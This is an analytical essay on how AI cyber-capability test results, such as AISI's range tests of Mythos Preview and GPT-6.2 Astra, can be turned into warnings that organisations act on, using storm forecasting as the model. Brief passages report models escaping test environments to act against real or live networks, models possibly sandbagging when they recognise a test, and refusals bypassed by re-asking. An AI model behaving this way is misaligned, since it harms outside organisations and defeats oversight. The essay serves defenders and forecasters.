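# Turning tests of frontier AI capabilities into warnings that organisations act on

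## What a capability test reports and what a warning must say

AI companies and government AI institutes test what the newest AI models can do. Some tests measure how well a model can break into computer networks. Since April 2026, security agencies and financial regulators in several countries have drawn on such results to tell hospitals, banks, utilities and other organisations to prepare for faster and more numerous attacks. A warning is a message that harm may come, meant to make its recipient act in time. A test result is not yet a warning because it only describes a model under test conditions, and the people who run a hospital want to know what it means for their hospital.

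Weather services have worked for much longer than AI testers on turning measurements into warnings that lead people to act, for example by cancelling ferries or clearing drains. Researchers have studied why some of these warnings work and others fail. Storm warnings are therefore an obvious source of lessons for AI, though differences between the two cases limit which lessons apply.

### What the testers measure

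A capability evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do. Testers care most about frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. To test cyber attack capabilities, they use small puzzles, in which the model must exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag", and larger exercises on a cyber range. A range is a simulated network of machines and services with vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker can exploit. The tester gives an AI agent (a model that can use tools and act over many steps) a goal, such as finding protected data, and leaves it to work alone. The same model may succeed on one run and fail on the next, so the tester repeats the run and counts the successes.

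The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a typical result in April 2026, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI tested Anthropic's model on The Last Ones, a range that imitates a company network. The attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes.

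A capability test shows that model M, with settings S and budget B, completed task T in k of n runs. The count may change if any of these conditions changes. AISI expected Mythos Preview to do better with a larger budget. It also gave the model access to the network and told it to attack, so 3 in 10 is the success rate once somebody has launched the attack. A hospital's chance of harm over the next year also depends on how often attackers try to break in and what stops working when they succeed. The hospital's network also differs from the test range, so the success rate there may be different.

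Developers run capability tests on their own models. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability when it launched the model in mid-November, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). A developer sees its model before anyone else does, but it also sells the model, so there is good reason to want a second tester's figures. AISI, which the British government set up in 2023, has studied more than 30 frontier systems, and its December results supported OpenAI's rating. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 shortly before its planned release as an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run outside the developer's control. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) placed it well below the newest frontier models at cyber attack. Epoch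 AI, an independent research group, gathered the public evidence on Mythos Preview after sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating.

### What the recipient needs to know

If the head of IT at a hospital reads that a model took over a simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, she cannot tell from that result what could happen to the hospital, how likely it is, how soon it could happen, or what to do about it. A harbour master would have the same problem if he received a pressure chart instead of a warning that the sea will probably come over the east quay after six this evening and that he should move the boats.

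AISI partly helped her when it wrote that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network. She can now ask whether her own systems are weakly defended, but she still does not know whether anyone is likely to attack them this winter. The agencies that write warnings have mostly been strongest on her last question. *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), a joint statement by the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US), lists five practical actions and refers to a timeline of months, but gives no probabilities.

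### From evidence to action

The warning chain runs from evidence to a forecast, a decision, a message and then action by the recipient. A British warning of 1 December 2026 shows these steps alongside those of a storm warning.

1. Evidence. Satellites and weather stations measure cloud, pressure and wind. AISI ran GPT-6.2 Astra through Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range, from 10 to 13 November, and the model solved it every time.
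2. Forecast. Meteorologists work out where the storm will go and how hard it will blow. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on cyber defence, judged it possible and perhaps likely that the latest models could break into some British company networks. It expected open-weight models to reach similar capability during 2027. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, a news item from an IT company, quotes both judgements.
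3. Decision. The forecaster on duty chooses whether to warn, which districts, and at what level. The NCSC chose to address all organisations, eighteen days after the testing ended and about two weeks after OpenAI had launched the model.
4. Message. A weather service sends its text to broadcasters and phones. The NCSC published a blog post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. Other bodies often pass such messages on: the NI Cyber Security Centre's *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity* boils earlier NCSC publications down to five steps for businesses in Northern Ireland.
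5. Action. The harbour master moves the boats. The hospital's technicians take an old server off the internet.

A failure at any step wastes the work done before it, so a better test does little for a hospital that never receives the message or has nobody free to act on it. As an illustration, if each of the five steps had an independent 80% chance of success, the whole chain would succeed about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

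Six terms describe what the chain has to deal with and how it can go wrong.

| Term | Meaning | Storm example | Cyber example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The thing that can do harm | A gale | Attackers equipped with a model that can carry out a whole network attack |
| Exposure | How far an organisation's systems lie within reach of the hazard | A clinic stands on the seafront | Anyone on the internet can reach a hospital's booking system |
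| Susceptibility | How badly an exposed organisation would fare | The clinic has a loose roof and no generator | The hospital has never tested its backups |
| False alarm | A warning with no harmful event after it | Ferries stay in port and the gale turns out to sea | An agency warns of attacks on one make of firewall and none come |
| Miss | A harmful event with no warning before it | A gale hits a town that expected a breeze | Attackers use a new tool for weeks before any agency mentions it |
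| Lead time | The time between a warning and the harm it concerns | 36 hours pass before the first damaging gust | Ten days pass between a warning about a flaw and the first break-in through it |

The hazard can also be an AI agent that acts wrongly with no attacker behind it. Australia's cyber agency issued an alert about this, *Risks of AI misalignment to Australian organisations*. AISI published a technical incident report after seeing such behaviour in one of its own exercises, which involved seven models and 122 runs on two ranges.

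Lead time is harder to estimate for AI than it appears in the table. The Decoder reports that AISI treats the gap between closed frontier models and open-weight ones as a window in which defenders can prepare. AISI recently estimated the gap at four to six months. If that gap holds, open-weight models would match GPT-6.2 Astra between mid-March and mid-May 2027, at the early end of the NCSC's forecast. But when AISI measured a narrowing gap earlier in 2026, it cautioned that the finding did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the latest jumps. The NCSC has also found some attackers buying access to models from illegal resellers, so not all attackers have to wait for open-weight models to catch up.

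### The alerts of April to December 2026

These are the main public warnings, in order of date.

- 23 April: New Zealand's NCSC, in *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026), gave senior leaders questions to put to their security teams.
- 30 April: the Australian regulator of banks and insurers, APRA, told firms that their controls were lagging behind their use of AI, as the company directors' institute recounts in AICD's *Government bodies and regulators sound warnings on developments in Artificial Intelligence* (2026).
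- By 3 May, the date of the entry in OECD's *UK NCSC Warns of AI-Driven Surge in Software Vulnerability Exploitation* (2026): the British agency told organisations to get ready for a flood of urgent software updates, in *Preparing for a 'vulnerability patch wave'*.
- By 22 May: the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) had issued two updates on frontier AI, and the markets regulator ASIC an open letter that firms had to put before their boards, according to AICD.
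- 22 June: the Five Eyes cyber security agencies called on business leaders to act.
- 19 August: US agencies warned of AI-generated scripts aimed at industrial controllers in water and other sectors, as Starks (2026) reported in *AI-fueled attacks pose 'active threat' to water, other sectors, U.S. agencies warn*.
- Around the end of August: more than 100 signatories, AI developers among them, told hospitals and companies that time to prepare was short, in an open letter covered in CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*.
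- 27 October: ASD described the threat from AI as unprecedented, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of 'unprecedented' AI threat* (2026).
- 3 November: the head of the UK's NCSC predicted a steep rise in incidents within months, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, and AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, in the agency's own notice, *Cyber chief*.
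- November: the FBI issued an advisory on ARTEX, a tool that automates much of a cyber attack, which Skinner (2026) describes in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*.
- 24 November: the UK's NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*.
- Late November: Swiss, Italian and German agencies issued similar alerts, which Otto (2026) collected in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks*.
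- 1 December: the US cyber agency CISA published a guide to defending against ARTEX and similar tools, on the same day as the NCSC post about Zero Energy.
- 5 December: the FBI warned of AI-enabled campaigns against government, law enforcement and other critical sectors.

The spring alerts warned of future attacks, but from August on, agencies increasingly described attacks already under way. Skinner notes that in its announcements the FBI traced the use of ARTEX back to at least August and the campaigns in its December warning to at least October. In late November, the British agency announced a rise that had begun in September. By the agencies' own dates, attacks had gone on for roughly two or three months before each public alert.

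Anyone scoring these warnings must first decide which one to count before calling a hospital that lost its systems in September a miss. The alert about the tool that attackers used against it would have come too late. The June statement came in time, and its advice on updating software and limiting exposure might well have helped, but it mentioned no tool and no particular kind of recipient.

### How far the comparison with weather holds

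Weather forecasters can compare thousands of past forecasts with what then happened. If their forecasts are calibrated, it rained on about 30 per cent of the days they gave a 30 per cent chance of rain. If it rained on half of those days, they know how to correct the next forecast. Nobody has a record like that for frontier AI, and the few forecasts that exist have gone out of date quickly. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber task that models could complete reliably was doubling every eight months. By February it had cut the figure to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded that projection as well, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI also spent five months building Zero Energy and expected it to last much longer than it did. Progress was faster than expected each time, which is a reason to distrust slow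 forecasts, but there are too few cases to show whether forecasts are calibrated.

CISA's guide, as quoted by Otto, says the new tools add speed and scale but don't change attackers' techniques or the flaws they target. If so, years of ordinary incident reports are still a fair guide to how intruders get in and what they do once inside, though a poor one to how many organisations will be hit next year.

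A storm also ends, so the forecaster can give the all-clear and everyone can see whether the warning was right. AI capability keeps rising, and nobody can take back an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Rising sea level is a closer comparison, because it raises the starting height of every later flood. An agency can still end a narrow warning, for instance when a supplier has fixed a flaw and the recipients have installed the fix, but a general warning about AI capability has no obvious end date at which to call it a false alarm. The sceptics whom Epoch AI set out to answer had pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and launched without a catastrophe. That is fair evidence against expecting disaster on launch day, but it does not show whether the danger was exaggerated, the safeguards worked, or attackers had yet to learn how to use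 the model.

Finally, attackers, unlike storms, can respond to a public warning. CISA's guide names several attack tools besides ARTEX. An analyst at the security firm Flashpoint told Otto that such tools are free, and that people on Russian-language forums were looking for tutors in how to run them. A government list of tools that work could help beginners choose. The added risk is probably small because the tools are already public, and defenders need to know what to look for, but storm forecasters never have to weigh such a risk. Attackers may also turn from organisations that heeded a warning to those that did not. A warning that works can also remove the evidence that it was needed. A weather station records the same wind speed whether or not people close their shutters, but a hospital that takes its old servers offline may never learn who would have attacked them.

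The lessons from weather warnings most likely to apply to AI alerts are about the reader. As with a flood warning, she has to notice the alert, understand it, believe it, see that it applies to her and find time to act. Her attention is limited, so the number of warnings also matters. ASD issued more than 4,400 in a year, 80 per cent more than the year before, according to The Straits Times. Even these lessons call for some care, because much of the weather research studied individuals and households deciding within hours or days about their own safety. A hospital decides through managers, budgets and suppliers, and whoever understands the warning is often not the one who can pay for the repair.

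## Judging what a test result says about real attacks

A security agency that receives a result such as Mythos Preview's 3 in 10 has to work out what criminals will be able to do with similar models, and by when. Its forecaster needs to know how much of the result could be luck, how the test differed from a real attack, how fast models are improving and how long it will be before attackers can use them.

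### What AISI tested in April

The Last Ones has about 20 machines on four subnets, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The model's task is to steal data from a protected internal database, which requires scouting the network, exploiting flaws, stealing login details and moving from machine to machine. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the attack's 32 steps into nine milestones, which let testers score partial progress.

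Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. On separate expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025, AISI found that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. It failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control equipment. The model got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so AISI learned little about its ability to attack the industrial equipment.

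The ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms on a real network. AISI concluded that it could not say whether Mythos Preview would be able to attack well-defended systems.

The figures soon changed. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model, finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had meanwhile finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 runs according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), and in 3 of 10 according to AISI's later post. Australia's cyber agency revised its bulletin on the same evidence.

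### How much chance there is in three out of ten

A model with a fixed chance of success will still score differently from one set of ten runs to the next. A confidence interval shows how wide that variation is. For k successes in n runs, with p = k/n and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the Wilson interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.3 and n = 10, this becomes (0.492 ± 0.343) / 1.384, or about 11% to 60%. If testers repeated the ten-run test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true success rate. The result is therefore consistent with Mythos Preview finishing the range about one time in nine, or more than half the time.

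The newer checkpoint succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, which gives an interval of 31% to 83% that overlaps heavily with the first. Two models with the same true success rate of 45% would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons, so the jump from three to six is weak evidence of improvement on its own. The newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, and this makes real improvement more likely.

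*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) recommends that testers report such intervals, along with the exact version of the model, its tools and its token budget. The version matters because a report that named only "Mythos Preview" could have cited either 3 in 10 or 6 in 10, depending on which of the two checkpoints it meant.

An attacker can also try more than once. AISI paid roughly $85 for a 100-million-token run with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so five attempts on one network would cost about $425. If each attempt independently had a 30% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five would be 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. At the two ends of the interval, it would be 44% and 99%. These figures are too high if defenders are watching the network, since a failed attempt may alert them, or if the model tends to fail at the same step every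 time. Still, 30% is probably the wrong estimate for a forecaster to use for a patient attacker with a small budget.

### Errors that more runs would not remove

The interval covers only repeat runs of the same model on the same network. A thousand more runs on The Last Ones would narrow it to a few points, but AISI would learn nothing new about a hospital's network. AISI had a sample of two networks for judging how models fare across different ones.

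One source of error is weak elicitation, where the tester fails to draw out everything the model can do. A larger token budget, better tools or better instructions might have produced more successes. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the 100-million-token limit, so weak elicitation probably made AISI's result too low. It also makes failures hard to interpret. In April a reader could have concluded that Mythos Preview couldn't solve Cooling Tower, but a later checkpoint of the same model did.

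The model may also recognise that it is in a test. The Singapore Consensus on AI safety research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) calls for evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested and may understate its harmful abilities. A simulated network with no staff and no clutter gives a model plenty of clues. But deliberate underperformance can only lower a score, so the worry applies to models that fail a range, not to those that solve it every time.

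The design of the test network can make an attack easier or harder. AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, addresses some of the objections to the April test. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its design. The network has encrypted or signed internal traffic and endpoint protection, which is software that blocks suspicious activity on each machine. AISI did not deliberately leave a route in. The models had to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) for an administrator account in the research part of the network.

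GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on AISI's hardened cyber range, which gives a 95% interval of 76% to 100% for its success rate. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) reports that its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. News reports often gave the time of its fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Models also did what AISI called original security research, which it had not previously seen in its ranges. They formed hypotheses about the defences, tested them and built their own tools.

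The test conditions still differed from a real attack in several ways, most of which appear in the accounts by Thesis9 and Zorz.

| Condition in the Zero Energy test | What a real attacker would meet | Likely effect on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody watched the network or responded | Some organisations have a security team on duty | Too high |
| A router error let the models reach protected internal services from the start | An outsider has to break in first | Too high |
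| Credential Guard, which protects stored login details in Windows, was off, and the software updates dated from before September 2026 | A well-kept network has both the protection and newer updates | Too high |
| The models ran without OpenAI's cyber safeguards | The public version has safeguards; a downloaded open-weight model may have none that last | Too high for users of the public version only |
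| The network was small, with no cloud services, staff or old equipment | Most networks are larger, with more ways in and more to search | Could go either way |
| The models had no internet access | Attackers can look things up and download tools | Too low |
| No human helped | A criminal can steer the agent when it gets stuck | Too low |

AISI originally gave agents internet access during tests to match what attackers have, as its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains. It tightened control of that access after agents in one test used it to act against real systems. The tighter control makes testing safer but less like a real attack.

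AISI calls the Zero Energy result "a floor, not a ceiling". That fairly describes what the models can do on such a range, but the result is not a minimum success rate against real organisations, because several of the conditions in the table made the task easier.

Another reason for care is that the security firm Irregular got a different result from AISI. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that attackers could use the model to pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but the model did not succeed against fully hardened targets. In AISI's test, the same model took over a hardened range 11 times out of 11. The router error may account for part of the difference, and "hardened" has no standard meaning. On Irregular's measure of how well models evade detection, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. If that result holds more widely, attackers have become much better at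 breaking in but hardly any better at staying hidden, so a monitored network may be considerably safer than Zero Energy was. AISI has not yet published a test that would settle this.

### How fast the models are improving

Newer models are usually on their way by the time an agency publishes a warning, so the forecaster also needs to estimate the trend. The usual measure is the time horizon, which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, developed for software tasks. Testers time skilled people on many tasks, let a model attempt the same tasks and fit a curve of the model's success rate against the time people took. The horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate, such as 50% or 80%.

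AISI uses the method for short, self-contained cyber tasks. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if the tasks resembled AISI's own and the model had 2.5 million tokens for each. If the horizon doubles every D months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/D) in a year, so small changes in D make a large difference to a 12-month forecast.

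Two other recent estimates of D are about a month either side of AISI's February figure of 4.7 months. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the safety research firm Lyptus Research tested ten professional security experts for comparison and found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated D at about 3.6 months for mostly software tasks. On a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, they found that public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours half the time.

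| Estimate | Kind of task | Doubling time | Growth in a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Cyber | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Cyber, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | Cyber, since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | Mostly software | 3.6 months | 10 times |

All of these show rapid growth, but they are less reliable than they look. AISI's suite had only six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest of which took 12 hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. Once a model solves every task, the suite cannot show whether its horizon is 15 hours or 150. This is partly why AISI kept the token limit low, since without that limit the success rates were too high to calculate a horizon. Longer tasks would help, but timing two experts on each of fifty 32-hour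 tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work.

The human times are uncertain too. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and estimated the rest. A pseudonymous reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), tested how much such uncertainty affects METR's figures. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less stable, because a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, or four to six months at a doubling time of 3.6 to 4.7 months. The forecaster can therefore trust the pace more than any predicted date for models passing a given level.

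AISI also found that its trend did not depend on any single model, since leaving out any one of them gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded the trend, and AISI said it could not tell whether they were the start of a faster trend or a one-off jump.

There is more disagreement about whether the trend applies outside the tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolated METR horizons with data on how AI performs on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or a year and a half at METR's latest rate, and Naam finds that it is growing. Epoch AI noted that the acceleration it measured was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check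 the answers and developers can easily train models on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff asked models to invent evaluations and found none of them useful.

This criticism seems to apply only partly to cyber attack. Breaking into a network is closer to programming than to choosing a research direction, because an agent can usually tell whether a password worked or a program ran. That makes it a good candidate for fast progress. But a failed attempt on a live network, unlike one on a test range, may lock the account or alert the defenders. It seems reasonable to expect real attacks to lag behind test-range results by less than Naam's year and a half, though nobody has measured the delay.

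### How long attackers have to wait

Criminals can use a capability only once it is available outside the laboratory, and the best-studied way for them to get it is through open-weight models. In mid-2026, AISI compared open-weight models with earlier closed ones. China's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on short cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, and got about as far on The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. This put open-weight models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated the lag at six to seven months. Bengio and colleagues estimate a lag of 3 to 12 months for capabilities in general.

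Open-weight models are also cheap to run. A full-length run on The Last Ones cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, which did not get as far. AISI met few safeguards in its tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers got round this by asking again a few times. Anyone with a model's files can also retrain it to refuse less.

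A lag in months is easy to misread when progress comes in jumps. AISI measured a lag of four to seven months by comparing open-weight models with closed models that predate Mythos Preview. Other developers may need longer to repeat a large jump than to repeat steady gains. However, the lag for Zero Energy should be counted from before GPT-6.2 Astra's launch in November, because GPT-6 Astra had the same capability.

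The NCSC found that some attackers already buy access to closed models from illegal resellers. Others misuse a public model by disguising their requests. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards than the version AISI tested, and it reserves a more permissive version for approved security users. Such measures slow attackers down, but one account stolen from an approved user would get around many of them. Anthropic reported in autumn 2025 that spies had carried out a large campaign almost entirely with AI, a case that Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes as the first of its kind.

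Booz Allen also argues that testing a model alone understates the risk, because attackers use a model together with tools and the software that connects them. The consultancy sells cyber defence, so it has an interest in saying this, but the point is sound. Needing these extra parts also slows attackers, since a criminal group that downloads a capable model on the day of its release still has to get them working. Free attack tools such as those in CISA's December guide shorten this stage. The whole delay may be close to zero for a well-funded intelligence service, while an ordinary criminal group probably has to wait for an open-weight model and then for somebody to package it.

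### How far to trust the developers

Developers see their models first, can test them without safeguards, and can watch how customers misuse them. But they also have commercial reasons to slant what they publish. A company that calls its model dangerous is also advertising its power, and can use the danger to justify selling to a few chosen customers. It may call a model safe to keep regulators away. Since the bias can run in either direction, the forecaster cannot correct for it by always assuming that developers overstate the danger.

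Outside testers reduce the problem but don't remove it, because they need the developer's cooperation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an example from outside cyber security. Anthropic gave METR access to internal evidence on how much AI was speeding up the company's research, then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say that evidence had been redacted, but readers have to take much of its reasoning on trust.

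AISI also depends on developers, for early access and for versions without safeguards, but it has no model to sell and it chooses the tests. The law firm Stephenson Harwood points out that AISI has also run the same cyber tests since 2023, so it could compare Mythos Preview with earlier models. When a developer's claim and an independent result agree, the forecaster can give the claim a good deal of weight. This happened with OpenAI's "Critical" rating for GPT-6.2 Astra. One of OpenAI's criteria is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal, and AISI saw Astra do that.

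### Was the alarm over Mythos overstated?

Anthropic restricted the first release of Mythos Preview to selected industry partners because of its hacking ability. Critics thought the company had presented one model's progress as a unique threat, and their best evidence was that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview within a month. Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance* concluded from this that Mythos Preview was more a sign of wider progress than a singular leap. AISI saw cyber skill as increasingly a by-product of general gains in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

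The critics were right that the model was not unique for long, but that should give a hospital little reassurance. If attack skills come with general progress, every leading developer will soon have a model with them, and one company's restraint gives defenders little extra time. Axios drew roughly that conclusion when it reported that the defenders' promised head start was disappearing faster than expected.

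Another objection was that The Last Ones was too easy. It had no defenders, so a model that finished it might still fail against any competent company. AISI had made the same point in its April report, and the result did not prove that well-defended networks would fall. Zero Energy has since weakened the objection considerably, except for networks with a security team on duty.

Evidence from outside the ranges makes it hard to argue that these skills exist only in simulations, though it doesn't show how common such attacks are. Bengio and colleagues report that new models raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. Booz Allen describes an incident in July in which a model escaped from its test environment and broke into another organisation's live network. It adds that by mid-August, suspected Chinese state actors had reportedly used autonomous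 tools against several government bodies in an Asian country. The jump in capability that caused alarm in April was real, but the danger doesn't come from a single model.

### Writing the forecast

Suppose the forecaster is writing in early December 2026. She wants to estimate the chance that criminal groups will have, within 12 months, an agent that can do to a real company roughly what GPT-6.2 Astra did to Zero Energy. She can break the question into parts and give each a number. The numbers here are illustrative.

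- She gives a 75% chance that an open-weight model reaches that level in time for criminals to use it. A lag of four to seven months would leave room to spare, but the latest jump may be hard to repeat, and a developer may decide not to release the files.
- If such a model appears, she gives a 65% chance that some criminal groups get it working against real networks before the year is out. They would need the right tools, and live networks are less forgiving than ranges.
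- If that route fails, she gives a 20% chance that some groups get there through resold access or by defeating the safeguards on a closed model.

The chance that at least one route works is 1 − (1 − 0.75 × 0.65) × (1 − 0.20) = 0.59, or about 60%. A more cautious colleague who chose 60%, 50% and 10% would get 37%, and a more worried one who chose 90%, 80% and 30% would get 80%. They could then see which step they disagree about, which is harder with only the final figures. She can also use the separate estimates to decide what to watch for. If an open-weight model reached that level next spring, the 75% would become 100% and the forecast would rise to 72%.

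Whatever words the agency later chooses for a chance of 60%, the forecast behind them should specify the attackers, the target, the amount of human help and the date, so that somebody can check it afterwards:

> There is a 60% chance that, by early December 2027, some criminal groups will be able to use an AI agent, without a skilled person steering it, to take over a company network that has standard automated defences but no security team on watch.

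## Working out which organisations would be hurt, and how badly

The forecaster's 60% covers only what some criminal groups will be able to do. A hospital's managers need to know how likely such an attack is to happen to them, and roughly how bad it would be. Weather services do something similar when they use a storm's strength to estimate the damage it will do, which they call impact-based forecasting.

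### What the weather will do

In October 2013, Tropical Cyclone Fitow flooded 97 roads in Shanghai. The city's weather service followed its procedures, raising the rain alert to orange at 5.36 am and to red at 7.38 am as rainfall passed the set levels. But it was the first day of school and work after a national holiday, and the commute was well under way by the time of the red alert. People asked why the warnings had come so late.

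The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) uses the case in its *WMO Guidelines on Multi-hazard Impact-based Forecast and Warning Services* (Fleming, Rogers and colleagues, 2015) to show how an accurate warning can fail. The guidelines also describe Tropical Cyclone Haiyan, which killed more than 6,200 people in the Philippines a month later. The national weather agency had given accurate, timely warnings of heavy rain and wind, but many people died in the storm surge, the sea water that the wind pushed ashore. The guidelines conclude that the authorities would probably have evacuated more people sooner if they had known more about that risk.

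The WMO advises forecasters to move from predicting what the weather will be to predicting what it will do. They need to know more at each stage. The weather examples below come from its guidelines, and the cyber examples are invented, except for the test result.

| Kind of warning | What the forecaster has to know | Weather example | Cyber equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | The hazard | 30 to 40 mm of rain tomorrow between 14.00 and midnight | An AI agent took over a hardened test network in 12 of 12 runs |
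| Impact-based, in general terms | The hazard and the susceptibility of whatever it may hit | 20 to 30 mm of rain, with possible road closures across the south-east | Organisations with old remote-access systems may lose control of their networks |
| Impact-based, for particular recipients | Hazard, susceptibility and exposure | Journeys on the A111 will probably take an hour longer tomorrow afternoon | This hospital may have to postpone operations, because attackers can reach its booking system through its old remote-access system |

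Researchers have tested whether wording of this kind changes what readers do. Whatever they found, working out the impacts is useful because the same hazard does different amounts of harm in different places. Croatia's weather service sets separate heat thresholds for eight towns. A maximum of 35.4°C counts as an extreme heat hazard in Gospić but falls just short of the lowest warning level in Knin. When the Met Office, the UK's weather service, modelled the risk of vehicles overturning in a storm in October 2013, the risk was not highest where the winds were strongest.

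AI test results are an extreme case of this. The score is the same for every reader, so differences in harm between two organisations come entirely from how attackers treat them and how well they are protected.

Fleming and colleagues describe three ways to estimate impact. The forecaster can calculate it from detailed data on exposure and susceptibility, ask experts who know the places and systems concerned, or assume that a stronger hazard does more harm. The AI alerts of 2026 mostly relied on that assumption. AISI took a step towards the second method when it mentioned small, weakly defended company systems, since it at least told readers what kind of network was at risk.

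### How likelihood and impact make a colour

The Met Office replaced fixed thresholds with impact-based warnings in 2011, according to its *How are weather warnings categorised?* Forecasters now place each event on a grid by how likely its impacts are and how severe they would be. The event's position on the grid determines whether the warning is yellow, amber or red.

The labels on the grid changed in October 2026. According to Netweather's *Warning matrix update ensures UK alerts display accurately on smartphones and apps*, likelihood now runs from low to very high, with a percentage for each level, and impact runs from minor through moderate and significant to extreme. Phone systems categorise alerts by their words, not their colour, and the old words had put British warnings in the wrong category. The flood agencies also took part in the change. Lattimore, Millard and colleagues (2026)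 explain in *Common Warnings Framework for flood risk in England and Wales* that agencies had used similar grids in different ways, and that recent storms had shown the need for consistent messages.

The Met Office describes the levels of impact in *What are the National Severe Weather Warning Service Impact tables?* At the moderate level, emergency services cope as part of their normal work. A significant impact endangers life and puts a short-term strain on those services. An extreme impact brings prolonged disruption and extensive damage.

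The April 2026 version of the Flood Forecasting Centre's *Flood Guidance Statement*, which uses the older labels, sets out a similar grid for England and Wales box by box.

| Likelihood | Minimal impact | Minor impact | Significant impact | Severe impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Green | Yellow | Amber | Red |
| Medium | Green | Yellow | Amber | Amber |
| Low | Green | Green | Yellow | Amber |
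| Very low | Green | Green | Yellow | Yellow |

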